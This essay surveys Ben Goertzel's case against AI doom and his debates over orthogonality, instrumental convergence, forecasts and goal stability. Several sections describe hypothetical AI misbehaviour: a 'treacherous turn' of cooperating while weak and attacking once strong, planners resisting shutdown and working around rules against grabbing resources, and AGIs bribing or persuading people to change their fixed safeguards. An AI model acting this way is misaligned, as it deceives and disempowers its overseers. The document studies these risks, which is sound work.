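# Ben Goertzel's case against AI doom, in his blogs and Substack

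## Who Ben Goertzel is, where he writes, and what he shares with the people he opposes

Ben Goertzel is an American AI researcher and entrepreneur who has spent most of his working life trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He helped popularise the term, started the main conference series on the subject, and now runs SingularityNET, an organisation that develops AI to run on many computers with no central owner. For about two decades he has argued in public with people who think AGI will very probably exterminate humanity. Goertzel thinks it could but probably will not, and that people should build it soon and in the open.

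His best-known opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The two men have known each other since the late 1990s, share many premises, and for a while belonged, at least formally, to the same organisation.

### Career, and the job at the Singularity Institute

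Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics in 1989 and taught at several universities before going into business. From 1997 to 2001 he was chief technology officer of Webmind, a New York company that sold text-analysis and market-prediction software while trying to build AGI. *Goertzel CV May 2021* lists a technical staff of more than 80 and $21 million that he helped to raise. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his October 2025 reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky was then developing a programming language, Flare, to create AGI, and he showed it to Goertzel on the same visit.

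After Webmind, Goertzel started Novamente, a smaller AI firm, and edited a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, which includes a chapter by Yudkowsky. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but the printed edition is dated 2007. He chaired a workshop on AGI in Maryland in 2006 and helped organise the first full AGI conference, in Memphis in 2008. That year he also launched OpenCog, an open-source AGI project whose successor, Hyperon, is his main technical work today. He founded SingularityNET in 2017.

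Accounts of his position at SIAI differ. The fullest is his own, in the October 2010 blog post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also hosts. SIAI and Novamente first funded OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel held the title of Director of Research while the institute was helping to fund the project. He directed only OpenCog, and other people ran the rest of the institute's research. He gave up the title after SIAI decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, but he was still an adviser in 2010.

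Fifteen years later Goertzel remembered the job as "Head of Research" and placed it in "the early aughts", but records from the time favour the later date. According to the January 2008 entry in OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, a copy of the project's 2009 wiki, SIAI was funding one full-time engineer and one part-time developer. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a university biography from shortly before the 2009 AGI conference, still gives him the title. Another biography, Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, describes him as responsible for directing the institute's research division, which he denied in 2010. The title still appears in introductions, such as Fridman (2020), *Ben Goertzel*, which presented him to podcast listeners as a former director of research at MIRI. Goertzel did hold the title, but he never led the people who developed the argument for doom.

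### The blogs and the outlook behind them

Goertzel's first blog, "The Multiverse According to Ben", was running by April 2005. That November, Goertzel (2005) described it as a place for personal experience and opinion, and that year's entries cover quantum theory, religion, time travel and the difficulty of selling software to biologists. Two posts matter most for the argument about doom. In the first, from August 2008, Goertzel (2008) introduced a paper on whether a mind that rewrites itself will keep its original goals, and warned readers that its equations proved nothing. The second is the "Scary Idea" post of 29 October 2010.

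His Substack, "Eurykosmotron", has run since at least October 2022, when Goertzel called there for a political movement devoted to the coming of superintelligence. Later posts include a sceptical assessment of ChatGPT (January 2023), "A Beneficial AGI Manifesto" (November 2023), an attack on the idea of provably safe AGI (May 2024) and the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares (1 October 2025). In the spring of 2026 he recruited there for a new organisation, OpenBGI. In 2015, between the two blogs, he also wrote a long journal review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

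*A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) sets out the philosophy behind Goertzel's views. He describes cosmism as a practical outlook centred on exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe, with joy, growth and choice as its main values. The name goes back to Russian thinkers such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. Someone who holds this outlook will count a future without superhuman minds as a serious loss, which helps explain why delaying them seems so harmful to him.

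Goertzel's friend Hugo de Garis, also an AGI researcher, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines called "artilects" (artificial intellects), would fight "Terrans", who want to prevent it, in a war that would kill billions. He called this "gigadeath", a word Goertzel now uses for extinction caused by AGI itself. The title of Goertzel's interview book *Between Ape and Artilect* also draws on de Garis's vocabulary. The book includes interviews with de Garis and two members of the Singularity Institute.

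Goertzel's most public project was Sophia, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics, where he was chief scientist from 2014 to 2019 and led the team behind the robot's software. Sophia's stage and television appearances led critics to accuse the company of hype, and Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, compared Sophia to stage magic. Goertzel told The Verge in 2017 that Sophia was not AGI but that its software was advanced. He added that a smiling face gives people a feeling that AGI may be near, which a lecture on probabilistic logic does not. This is a better defence against a charge of lying than against one of hype, because the software did not justify that feeling.

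### The argument he answers

In 2010 Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for it, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. So he put one together himself, from conversations and from what he could find online. In plain words the 2010 version runs:

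1. Of all the minds that could exist, very few would care about human beings.
2. Human values are complicated and fragile, so an AGI whose values are only roughly human will probably drift into having little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level it is fairly likely to improve itself at great speed (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the designers have proved beforehand that the machine will stay friendly, what comes out of the takeoff will very probably not respect people's right to exist.

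This is an opponent's reconstruction, and Yudkowsky might well have put it differently, but it is not a caricature. Goertzel granted that the reasoning makes sense for anyone who accepts the premises. He found the claim about the space of possible minds "reasonably plausible" and the other three much less plausible.

### How much of it he accepts

Goertzel agrees with Yudkowsky that minds far above the human level are possible, and has done so since they argued side by side on the Extropy email list in the late 1990s. Many members of the list expected people with some upgrades to stay in charge. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a May 2026 debate, Goertzel told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he and Yudkowsky belonged to a minority, perhaps a tenth of the list, who thought this absurd. He argues partly from physics, since a given quantity of matter and energy could in principle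 store and process many orders of magnitude more information than a brain does. He also argues from evolution, noting that nobody thinks the cheetah is the fastest runner the laws of physics allow, and he sees no reason to treat the human brain differently. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, also endorsed Bostrom's comparison, in which the gap between a superintelligence and a person will look more like the gap between a person and a mouse than the gap between Einstein and the village idiot.

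He also accepts that AI could kill everyone. In 2010 he agreed with Bostrom that AGI is a potential existential risk, and in 2026 he went further than Shapira had asked him to, saying that superintelligence isn't even necessary. He said a next-generation coding assistant with a connection to American military systems and a bug in the wrong place might get control of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, though he allowed that this might kill a large part of humanity rather than all of it. Shapira divides the case for doom into whether superintelligent AI *can* kill everyone and whether it *will*, and the two men agreed that it can.

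Goertzel has moved towards his opponents on the speed of takeoff. In his 2010 post, he considered a hard takeoff possible. He couldn't estimate the odds, but thought it very unlikely before some system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. By 2026 he expected a massive jump in capability within six to twelve months of the first human-level AGI. He told Shapira that an AGI that can program as well as people do could rewrite its own software to use the same hardware ten or a hundred times more efficiently. Over another year or two, changes to existing chip factories might add a similar gain, and after that the machine might invent new kinds of hardware. The only reason he gave for expecting the jump to take months rather than a week was that a sensible AGI would be cautious about modifying its own mind.

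The two statements are compatible, because the later one concerns what happens after AI reaches the human level and the earlier one mostly concerns progress toward it. But the practical difference is large, because on his later account the slow period, when researchers can study and correct immature systems, ends less than a year before machines become significantly superhuman. He acknowledges the danger that if rival governments each own an AGI, neither machine can risk being cautious, and the pause he hopes for won't happen.

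### His forecasts and how they fared

Goertzel has been giving dates for AGI for more than twenty years. In December 2005 he wrote that it was "very possible with 3-8 years effort" by a small, brilliant team with a good design, such as his own, and complained in the same post that he could not find the money to pay such a team. Three later forecasts all pointed to 2016 for the Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world. A 2006 talk was titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and the version at the 2007 Singularity Summit was "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". By the 2009 summit he had seven years left, according to The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter noted with some amusement the caveat about trying.

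Others at those meetings were more confident than Goertzel about when AI would arrive. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur at the 2007 summit, thought it would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it before 2030. In early 2007, Goertzel (2007) wrote that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and gave Microsoft's inability to schedule the next version of Windows as an example.

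When Shapira put the ten-year forecast to him in 2026, Goertzel replied that it had always depended on effort. "The species certainly didn't" try, he said, until ChatGPT startled the people who control the money. Shapira accepted this. It is a fair reading of the title, but it has two problems. A forecast that depends on effort should stay at ten years until someone makes the effort, yet Goertzel's count fell to nine and then to seven as the years passed. In 2014 he published a book of essays with "ten years" in the title again. The effort he thought necessary has also grown. In 2005 he wanted a small team. In *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly* (2010), he set out the minimal team for reasonably fast progress and noted that his answer had hardly changed in five years. In 2026 the missing effort was that of trillion-dollar companies and governments. In his defence, nobody ever funded the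 small team on the terms he described, so the original claim has never had a proper test.

The later forecasts have no such condition. In 2015 Goertzel expected human-level AGI in one to two decades (2025 to 2035), with the Singularity following well under 16 years later. Early in 2024 he told Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that machines with the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day" were three to eight years off, which gives 2027 to 2032. In October 2025 he estimated roughly 2029, possibly a little sooner, and in the debate with Shapira he kept 2029 as the central date, with 2027 and 2032 as plausible alternatives. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, written the same spring, he thought AGI might come in as little as 12 to 18 months but could easily take 36 to 48. These forecasts are largely consistent with one another, and none has yet failed.

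In February 2024 Goertzel thought that an early prototype framework for AGI might be operating within a year, according to a news report that BillK (2024) passed on to the Extropy list in *‘Baby AGI’ could be a reality in early 2025*. Two years later Goertzel said his team's infrastructure existed "in early but scalable form", and the team still had to build the full human-level architecture on top of it. The "baby AGI" of the headline had not arrived, but if "framework" means the software foundations, his prediction was roughly right and perhaps a little early.

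### Why he will not give a probability of doom

Goertzel grants that AGI is near, that superintelligence will follow quickly and that it could kill everyone. When Shapira asked how likely that outcome is, Goertzel answered that nobody has a rational way to estimate it and that, if he had to pick a number, he would say "π percent" because pi is a very nice number. He was joking, so the figure should not be counted as an expert estimate.

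Shapira kept pressing for a number, asking whether a figure below 0.01 per cent, as someone like LeCun might give, was reasonable. Goertzel said it might be, but it struck him as optimistic about geopolitics. He thought the chance of doom *without* AGI was higher than that, given nuclear weapons, future bioweapons and the people in charge of them. When Shapira asked whether there was at least a 10 per cent chance of civilisation going catastrophically wrong by 2100, Goertzel would not say. He called trying to pin down such odds "a fool's game" and said a number would not change what he did with his life.

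Goertzel has held this position since at least 2005, when he concluded, writing about science and technology in general, that we have no way of knowing "the probabilities of transcension versus destruction". This is a reasonable protest against false precision, but Shapira had a reason for pressing. If civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of destroying itself anyway, even a very dangerous AGI might be worth the gamble, whereas at 10 per cent it makes more sense to go slowly. Goertzel compared these two risks himself when he told Shapira in the same conversation that beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humanity from annihilating itself, but he declines to estimate either one even roughly.

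## Why he thinks extinction is possible but not likely

Goertzel's reply to the argument for doom is that nobody has shown extinction to be likely. In the 2010 post, which IEET hosts, he wrote that pointing out a frightening possibility "is a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely". In October 2025 he called this the post's main idea and said the central point of his answer to Yudkowsky and Soares wasn't new.

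Goertzel's 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shows that their disagreement is narrow. Goertzel tended to agree that superintelligence is physically possible, that self-improving machines are a very likely route to it, and that people will find it very hard to predict how such machines develop. He even tended to agree that an AGI free to rewrite itself will probably abandon its original goals. He agreed only in part that its later goals would have little to do with human values, and he mostly rejected the conclusion that humanity would then go extinct.

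The review was also his answer to Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all recently raised the alarm about AI. He responded to Bostrom's book rather than to their individual statements because he thought the book might have helped provoke them. His view of Bostrom had changed by then. In 2010 he listed Bostrom among the futurists who did not accept the Scary Idea. Five years later he called the book the most rigorous presentation of that idea so far, while admitting that Bostrom never says outright that doom is probable.

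### Random minds and built ones

The argument Goertzel reconstructed in 2010 starts from the claim that very few of all possible minds would care about people. At the time he mostly did not challenge this. By 2015 he had a better reply, that people will build AGI from their own ideas, teach it and put it to work for at least some human beings, so it will come from a small and heavily biased subset of possible minds rather than being drawn at random. In 2025 he called such machines our "mind children". He told Shapira in 2026 that worrying about random minds was like worrying that a random child wouldn't love him, when he had raised his own children in a specific way.

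He is right that the counting argument fails, and an example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose there are a million possible minds, 100 of them friendly, and that within any given set, people are equally likely to build each mind.

| Where the mind comes from | Minds in the set | Friendly minds | Chance of a friendly mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible minds | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Designs that careful builders would reach | 200 | 80 | 40% |
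| Designs that careless builders would reach | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Nobody could work out the builders' 40 per cent or 5 per cent chance of making a friendly mind from the 0.01 per cent chance of drawing one at random. The careless builders' 5 per cent is 500 times better than a random draw, but they still end up with an unfriendly mind 19 times out of 20. Goertzel's reply removes one reason for thinking doom likely, but it doesn't show which builders we resemble.

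His own view about changing goals makes the odds worse. Suppose the AGI rewrites itself ten times, each rewrite has a 95 per cent chance of preserving its friendliness, and an unfriendly mind never turns friendly. The chance that it is still friendly after all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, which cuts the careful builders' 40 per cent to 24. If each rewrite has only an 80 per cent chance of preserving friendliness, their chance falls to about 4 per cent. Goertzel is right that the descendants of a taught mind aren't random either, but changes that aren't random can still be bad for us.

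Safety writers also have an argument that does not depend on random minds. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, argued that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly aim at something other than what people want, because what people want is complex, fragile and unclear even to them. This applies even if the AGI's makers try hard to get its values right. Goertzel had already said in 2010 that he doubted human values were especially fragile, since they have changed throughout history and take many forms today. But all of those values belonged to people with human bodies and childhoods, so they are little evidence of how a slightly wrong copy would behave in a machine.

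The 2025 post has a similar gap. In it, Goertzel accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader commented that their book makes a narrower claim, about superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current technologies". That means the minds that companies grow by training neural networks, which are a specific set and not a random one. Goertzel doesn't answer this narrower claim, though he may be closer to it than his reply suggests, because he distrusts those systems himself. He doesn't think scaling up language models will produce AGI, and he thinks systems designed for reflection and moral agency, as he intends Hyperon to be, are more likely to turn out well than ones that only learn to predict the next word.

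### Orthogonality and interdependency

In the dialogue, Goertzel quoted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Under this thesis, a machine could be brilliant at science and engineering and have no goal except making paperclips. Goertzel proposed instead an "interdependency thesis" that "Intelligence and final goals are in practice highly and subtly interdependent". Both could be true, since Bostrom is talking about which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist and Goertzel about which ones are likely to arise.

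In the 2015 review, Goertzel argued that something can be possible in principle but too unlikely to worry about. His example was that the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao. He also doubted that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and thought that some kinds of mind would be very bad at pursuing some kinds of goal.

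Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. He thought it would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. Goertzel objected that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. He said calculating pi doesn't need a superintelligence, so a system with that goal and a connection to the real world would very likely end up with "some different, less idiotic goal". One reader of the dialogue replied that pi was a terrible example, because plenty of people already spend their lives on it happily, proving theorems about it and building special supercomputers to calculate it.

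Muehlhauser asked why a system would ever decide that its own goal was stupid. It would need some standard to judge the goal by, and a machine whose only goal involves pi has no other standard. He suggested replacing the word "intelligence" with "optimization power", meaning roughly the ability to make the world match one's preferences, whatever they are. A machine with a lot of optimization power and the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would be very good at solving it, by whatever means necessary.

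Goertzel gave his best answer three years later, in the review. He explained that even OpenCog, which he designed around explicit goals, is only guided by them, and that other processes in the system can help redefine them. If so, the machine can gradually lose its goal without ever having to evaluate it. I find this mechanism plausible, but the same processes could erode a concern for human beings as easily as an obsession with pi.

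A comment under *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* urged Muehlhauser and his allies to stop citing the orthogonality thesis, since an opponent can weaken it by turning to what happens in practice. The commenter thought they could just say that neither side knows anything useful about which goals are compatible with very great optimising power. This was good advice, and Shapira did something similar in 2026 when he separated three claims: that a highly intelligent AI with repellent values could exist, that such AIs are common among possible AIs, and that people will actually build one. Goertzel thought such an AI probably could exist, was less sure that such AIs are common, and agreed that what matters is whether people build one.

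His language has become harsher, but his position has barely changed. He called the thesis "misguided" in 2012 and "a very dishonest and misleading idea" in 2026. Both times he accepted that it might be true in principle but said that this didn't matter.

More importantly, he admitted in the same debate that he had tried to convince himself an AGI which starts out nasty would probably become compassionate as it grew, but hadn't "quite managed to yet". If greater intelligence reliably brought better values, the nasty machine should improve. Under the interdependency thesis, intelligence and good values are only strongly correlated, so he hasn't contradicted himself. But the correlation can't be much comfort if a machine that begins badly doesn't improve as it gets smarter, because the outcome then depends almost entirely on how the machine starts out.

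In 2025 Goertzel added that language models had already shown that intelligence and values are not orthogonal, and that the way training has successfully shaped the models' behaviour hints that machines can learn values. I think the evidence about training counts against his first point. If a company can make a model kinder or crueller while leaving it about equally clever, then its values and intelligence vary separately, at least to that extent.

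### Survival, resources and the words "wide range"

If people do build a machine with an odd goal, the reason to expect it to be dangerous is instrumental convergence. Bostrom, following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, argued that some things, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact and acquiring resources, are useful for "a wide range of final goals". He inferred that many intelligent agents will pursue them.

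Goertzel accepts that such things are often useful but rejects the inference. In the review he asked whether a wide range of goals meant 10 per cent of them, 90 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Nobody knows enough to say. In the dialogue he said he'd be more willing to accept the inference if Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible final goals", but he would then deny the premise. He also suspected Bostrom of assuming that something like natural selection would produce these agents, when engineers might design them with care. He thought the whole idea was a bit like a dog supposing that a future super-dog will mainly want sex, meat and running around in fields.

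Muehlhauser replied with an argument that doesn't depend on natural selection. He said that a system is intelligent because it works out plans for reaching its goals and doesn't just follow fixed rules. A planner whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to calculate more digits of pi will both notice that they can't succeed if someone switches them off, and that more computers would help. Designers might add rules against grabbing computers, but a superhuman planner would see that it could do better by finding a way around those rules.

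Goertzel again pointed to the weakness of the phrase "wide range" and doubted that superhuman minds would be optimisers at all. He didn't say where the reasoning about plans goes wrong. That reasoning requires only that the machines people actually build make long-term plans, which people have obvious reasons to want. It doesn't require a percentage of all possible goals. Goertzel himself described OpenCog as "far more goal-driven than any human being".

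In a more original argument, he imagines two powerful AGIs competing, each designing a successor. System A will build anything that looks effective, while system B will only build something that preserves its own identity. A has more designs to choose from, so its successors will probably win. A system that insists on keeping its original goals has the same disadvantage as B. If he is right, the strongest AGIs may be the ones that have stopped trying to preserve either their identity or their goals.

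Goertzel's story of competing AGIs is a difficulty for Omohundro's list of AI drives, but it isn't reassuring. The winners are the systems that care most about "creating the most powerful successor systems", so they still pursue power even though they aren't attached to themselves. A system willing to drop any goal that slows it down would presumably drop kindness too, if kindness slowed it down. Goertzel asked why a universe of such systems should be hostile to traditional human beings, and thought Bostrom hadn't explained this. He also doesn't expect a simple contest between AGIs, so the example is limited evidence for either side.

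Goertzel also objects that we are interested in resources because we have never had enough of them. In the review he expected the abundance that advanced nanotechnology could bring to change what minds want. In *Robust Cognitive Strategies for Resource-Rich Minds* (2023), he argued that scarcity also shapes how a mind works as a whole, and that minds with plenty of computing power might work quite differently. That may be true, but a planner with an open-ended goal can always use more resources, so abundance would only help if the machine's goals set some limit on how much it needed.

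In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", a machine hides these motives, cooperating while it is weak and attacking once it is strong. Goertzel said that nobody can rule this out, but that there's no reason to think it especially likely. He proposed studying it in AIs below the human level, to find out when agents turn on their makers and whether a good relationship with the makers makes this less likely. These experiments would be useful, but a machine that waits until it is strong would behave well in them.

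### Why he doesn't think of minds as optimisers

Much of this comes down to what intelligence is. The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose definition Goertzel mentioned to Shapira, measure an agent by how much reward it can collect across every environment a computer could simulate. In simplified notation:

score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in one environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. Hutter's AIXI agent would get the highest possible score, but nobody could build it because it would need unlimited computing power. The score doesn't depend on what the reward is for. An agent can earn it by curing diseases or by making paperclips, so anyone who pictures intelligence this way will find orthogonality natural.

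Goertzel used to think something similar. In his first book, in 1993, he defined intelligence as "The ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". In 2015 he still found this definition useful for building AI, but he no longer thought it would describe a superintelligence. He had come to prefer "open-ended intelligence", an idea from David Weinbaum (known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They see a mind as a self-organising system with two drives that both conflict and cooperate: one to maintain its boundaries and identity, and one to grow into something new. On this view, goals are temporary descriptions of what a mind is doing, and the mind may suddenly drop one it cherished.

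His best example is a growing child, who gets better at pursuing what they wanted at three but also becomes interested in different things. A machine that must maximise its original goals for ever can't develop in this way. Goertzel admits you could probably describe any finite system, including a person, as maximising some mathematical function. He compares this to epicycles, the extra circles that made Ptolemy's earth-centred model fit the observed movements of the planets.

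The idea gives him a good reply to one kind of scare story. Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make us smile and paralyses our faces into permanent grins. Goertzel thinks this is an argument only against AIs that work from a short, explicit instruction. A machine that absorbed human values by living and working with people wouldn't have a one-line goal to take literally, though he concedes that it might still learn the wrong lessons.

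The idea is a weaker answer to the broader worry. Shapira told him in 2026 that AIs are getting steadily better at bringing about the outcomes they aim for, and that their success could mean our failure because we all live "on the same game board". Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". When Shapira asked whether the machines' measured ability to get results would nevertheless rise exponentially, he said "Sure", and compared it to his own ability to beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at tag, which doesn't sum up his life. That's a fair point, but the children still lose, and Shapira's worry is about what happens when a far stronger party wants something incompatible with what we want, whether or not winning is the point of its existence.

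This idea is also in tension with what Goertzel says about survival. In 2015 he suspected that self-preservation was a human or biological notion that advanced AGIs might leave behind. Ten years later he wrote that open-ended intelligences "seek both survival and self-transcendence". So survival, the most familiar of Bostrom's convergent goals, is one of the two basic drives in the theory Goertzel prefers. He could say that the drive to grow keeps the drive to survive in check. But when Shapira asked whether the drive to grow makes AGI safer, Goertzel found the question odd and answered "on the whole, sure". His main reason was that the alternative was to fix the values of one slice of society in 2026 inside a superintelligence for ever.

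### Does compassion grow with intelligence?

In 2025 Goertzel offered some evidence from nature that intelligence and kindness go together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to show more warmth. Humans are more intelligent than other mammals and extend their compassion more widely. He says this is because our greater general intelligence lets us empathise with creatures unlike ourselves.

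He was much less sure in 2010. He thought enough real-world intelligence *might* bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages "squashing other sentiences", but he wasn't "terribly certain of this, any more than I'm terribly certain of its opposite". Everything he cites in the 2025 post was already known in 2010, except the behaviour of language models. In 2026 he admitted that he had failed to convince himself about the nasty AGI, which puts him nearer to his old uncertainty.

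The animal evidence is weak because evolution may explain both intelligence and compassion. Mammals feed and protect their young, and many live in groups, where cleverness and care for others are both useful. AI systems don't evolve in families, so a company could build one that is clever but doesn't care about others. Human psychopaths show that even people can be clever without caring. People are also a mixed example of wide compassion, because they don't always act on their empathy. We can sympathise with a pig and still farm pigs by the million.

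### Whether "not shown to be likely" means "unlikely"

Goertzel thinks his opponents present intuitions as conclusions, which he finds especially irritating in people who pride themselves on being rational. In the 2012 dialogue he told Muehlhauser that in these discussions "the strings of reason are pulled by the puppet-master of intuition". In his view, people at the institute intuit that AGI will kill everyone, but they can defend only the claim that it plausibly might. In the 2015 review he added that Bostrom and Yudkowsky understand probability well, but write "probably" and "almost surely" because they have no rational basis for a number. He also noted that Bostrom has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" and none that asks whether the default is utopia.

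His complaint has some merit, and others share it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their AI work will destroy the world, wrote that the safety community still has no standard argument to respond to, though they thought the book by Yudkowsky and Soares came closest. Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI don't seem to have published a reply to Goertzel's post about the book.

A bad argument for a conclusion isn't evidence against it. If someone says a bridge will almost certainly collapse but can't show you the calculation, you still need some other reason to conclude that it will probably stand, such as the record of similar bridges. There are no earlier superintelligences to compare. In 2025 Goertzel wrote of a superintelligence with vast understanding and narrow, psychopathic goals that "there is no rational reason to assume it's likely", but someone equally strict could say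 the same about assuming it's unlikely.

Goertzel told Muehlhauser he had a strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but that he could fully defend only the claim that it *might*. "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition," he wrote. In 2015 he thought the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high" and called this a subjective estimate.

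He did give Muehlhauser a reason why the two intuitions shouldn't count equally in practice. He said that in a modern democracy, a rough intuition is often enough to *try* something, while stopping other people from trying it takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. Most technology gets built this way, and the rule usually works well because the people who take the risk bear much of the loss. It doesn't suit an AGI that could kill everyone, because people who never agreed to the experiment would die too.

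## How he would give an AGI good values and keep them

Goertzel gave Shapira a three-step recipe for starting the first AGI well. The first step is to build an AGI that has motives at its core and tries to understand itself and others, instead of wrapping a thin layer of software around a program that predicts the next word. The second is to put compassion and benefit to others among its top goals. The third is to raise it by working with it on things that help people while it matures. He thought this was no harder than other major engineering projects, such as building a bridge, and expected more trouble from politics and fundraising.

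### Raising a machine like a child

Goertzel compares the last step to bringing up children. He says a child raised like an attack dog may turn on its parents, while a child raised with love often turns out well, though there is no guarantee. He has five children and told Shapira that the three adults are "pretty nice people". Shapira objected that it's hard to tell how much of their compassion was there from birth. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is inborn and that a loving upbringing brings it out. He said a machine's architecture has to supply that capacity.

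Here Goertzel concedes most of the objection. Evolution gave his children their capacity for compassion, so he never had to design it. His success as a father suggests that upbringing works on a mind that already has this capacity, but it doesn't show that engineers can build such a mind.

In *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, Goertzel sketched one possible design, an AGI that judges every situation along two scales. One runs from protecting its own identity to outgrowing it, and the other from accepting events to acting compassionately to change them. The combinations give four viewpoints, which he likens to voices on an internal council. In his example, the AGI advises David, whose husband has decided to have his mind radically enhanced. Almost nobody who does this regrets it, but David wonders whether people with altered minds can judge the change fairly. The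 system would record strong evidence on both sides, where ordinary logic would just register uncertainty. It would favour actions on which the four viewpoints agree.

Goertzel expects that such a system wouldn't want to manipulate people, because manipulation would conflict with some of its viewpoints. But agreement among viewpoints only measures how coherent a mind is. A tyrant can also be free of inner conflict, so the system's kindness still has to come from the values in those viewpoints. Goertzel calls the work early-stage and has tested it only in toy simulations.

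### Whose values it would learn

In 2008 Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj proposed that an AGI would develop ethically in stages, as psychologists such as Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought children do. It would begin with no ethics, learn conventional rules, and then develop a mature and finally an "enlightened" ethics. They thought it would advance by combining two skills, simulating other minds and reasoning under uncertainty. This describes how a machine might come to understand ethics, but understanding other minds also helps with deceiving people.

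Yudkowsky proposed a different way to choose the values, called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The machine would work out what humanity would agree to want if people knew more, reasoned better and discussed their values at length. In the 2010 post that IEET hosts, Goertzel called this "incredibly infeasible" but great science fiction. His alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, is a consistent set of goals and beliefs close to the ones people hold now. Finding this set takes less guesswork, but it preserves more of our mistakes. An aggregate of the world's values in 1700 might well have included slavery. An extrapolation might have dropped it, but people in 1700 would have had to trust the machine's prediction of what they would one day think.

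Goertzel set out two theses in a 2016 paper. The value learning thesis is that an AGI which learns human values through interaction and experience, as it grows towards human level, will probably adopt them sincerely. The value evolution thesis is that an AGI that starts with human-like values and keeps rewriting itself will end up with roughly the values humans would have if they kept upgrading their own brains. He admitted that neither was proven. Even if the second is true, it shouldn't reassure anyone who worries about what heavily upgraded humans would want, because the AGI would want roughly the same things.

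### Goal drift and the GOLEM design

An AGI raised with good values might not keep them. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel (2008) described "goal drift", in which a system that rewrites its code many times ends up with different goals as an unintended side effect. A system has goal stability if its top goals survive the rewriting. He said at the time that he hadn't solved the problem.

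His most direct attempt was a design called GOLEM. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, offered an "informal but careful argument" that it could preserve its first goals while becoming radically more intelligent. In outline, it tests a change like this:

1. A search program proposes a new version of the program that runs the AGI.
2. A prediction program uses the system's records of its past to estimate what the world would be like if the new version took over.
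3. A goal evaluator, which the system isn't supposed to alter, scores those predicted worlds against the original goal.
4. A fixed supervising program adopts the new version only if it scores better than the alternatives.

The search and prediction programs can improve too, and the system tests a new predictor by checking how well it would have forecast recorded events. The system always judges new versions by the original goal, so a version can't pass by lowering the standard. But the method depends on good predictions about the whole world, and Goertzel wrote in 2010 that these would take far too much computing power. He called GOLEM "horribly computationally inefficient" next to OpenCog, the system he was actually building.

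He later gave a second reason for doubting such designs. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) argued that a system with some fixed parts and some adaptable ones will often find ways around the fixed ones, and might even persuade or bribe people to change them. GOLEM's evaluator and supervisor are fixed parts of this kind.

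### Why he doesn't expect a proof of safety

In 2010, Goertzel had three main objections to the demand for a provably safe AGI. A proof about a physical machine relies on our current understanding of the laws of physics, which physicists revise. Nobody knows how to state "friendliness" as a goal precise enough to use in a theorem. And he suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

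Yudkowsky answers that the AI could prove, before each rewrite of itself, that the new version would pursue the same goals as the old one, though nobody could prove that the outside world will turn out well. He wants proof and not just good odds because small risks add up over many rewrites.

This answers much of the objection about physics, because the AI would prove something about its code. It doesn't answer the objection about friendliness, because an AI could prove that it will keep the wrong goal.

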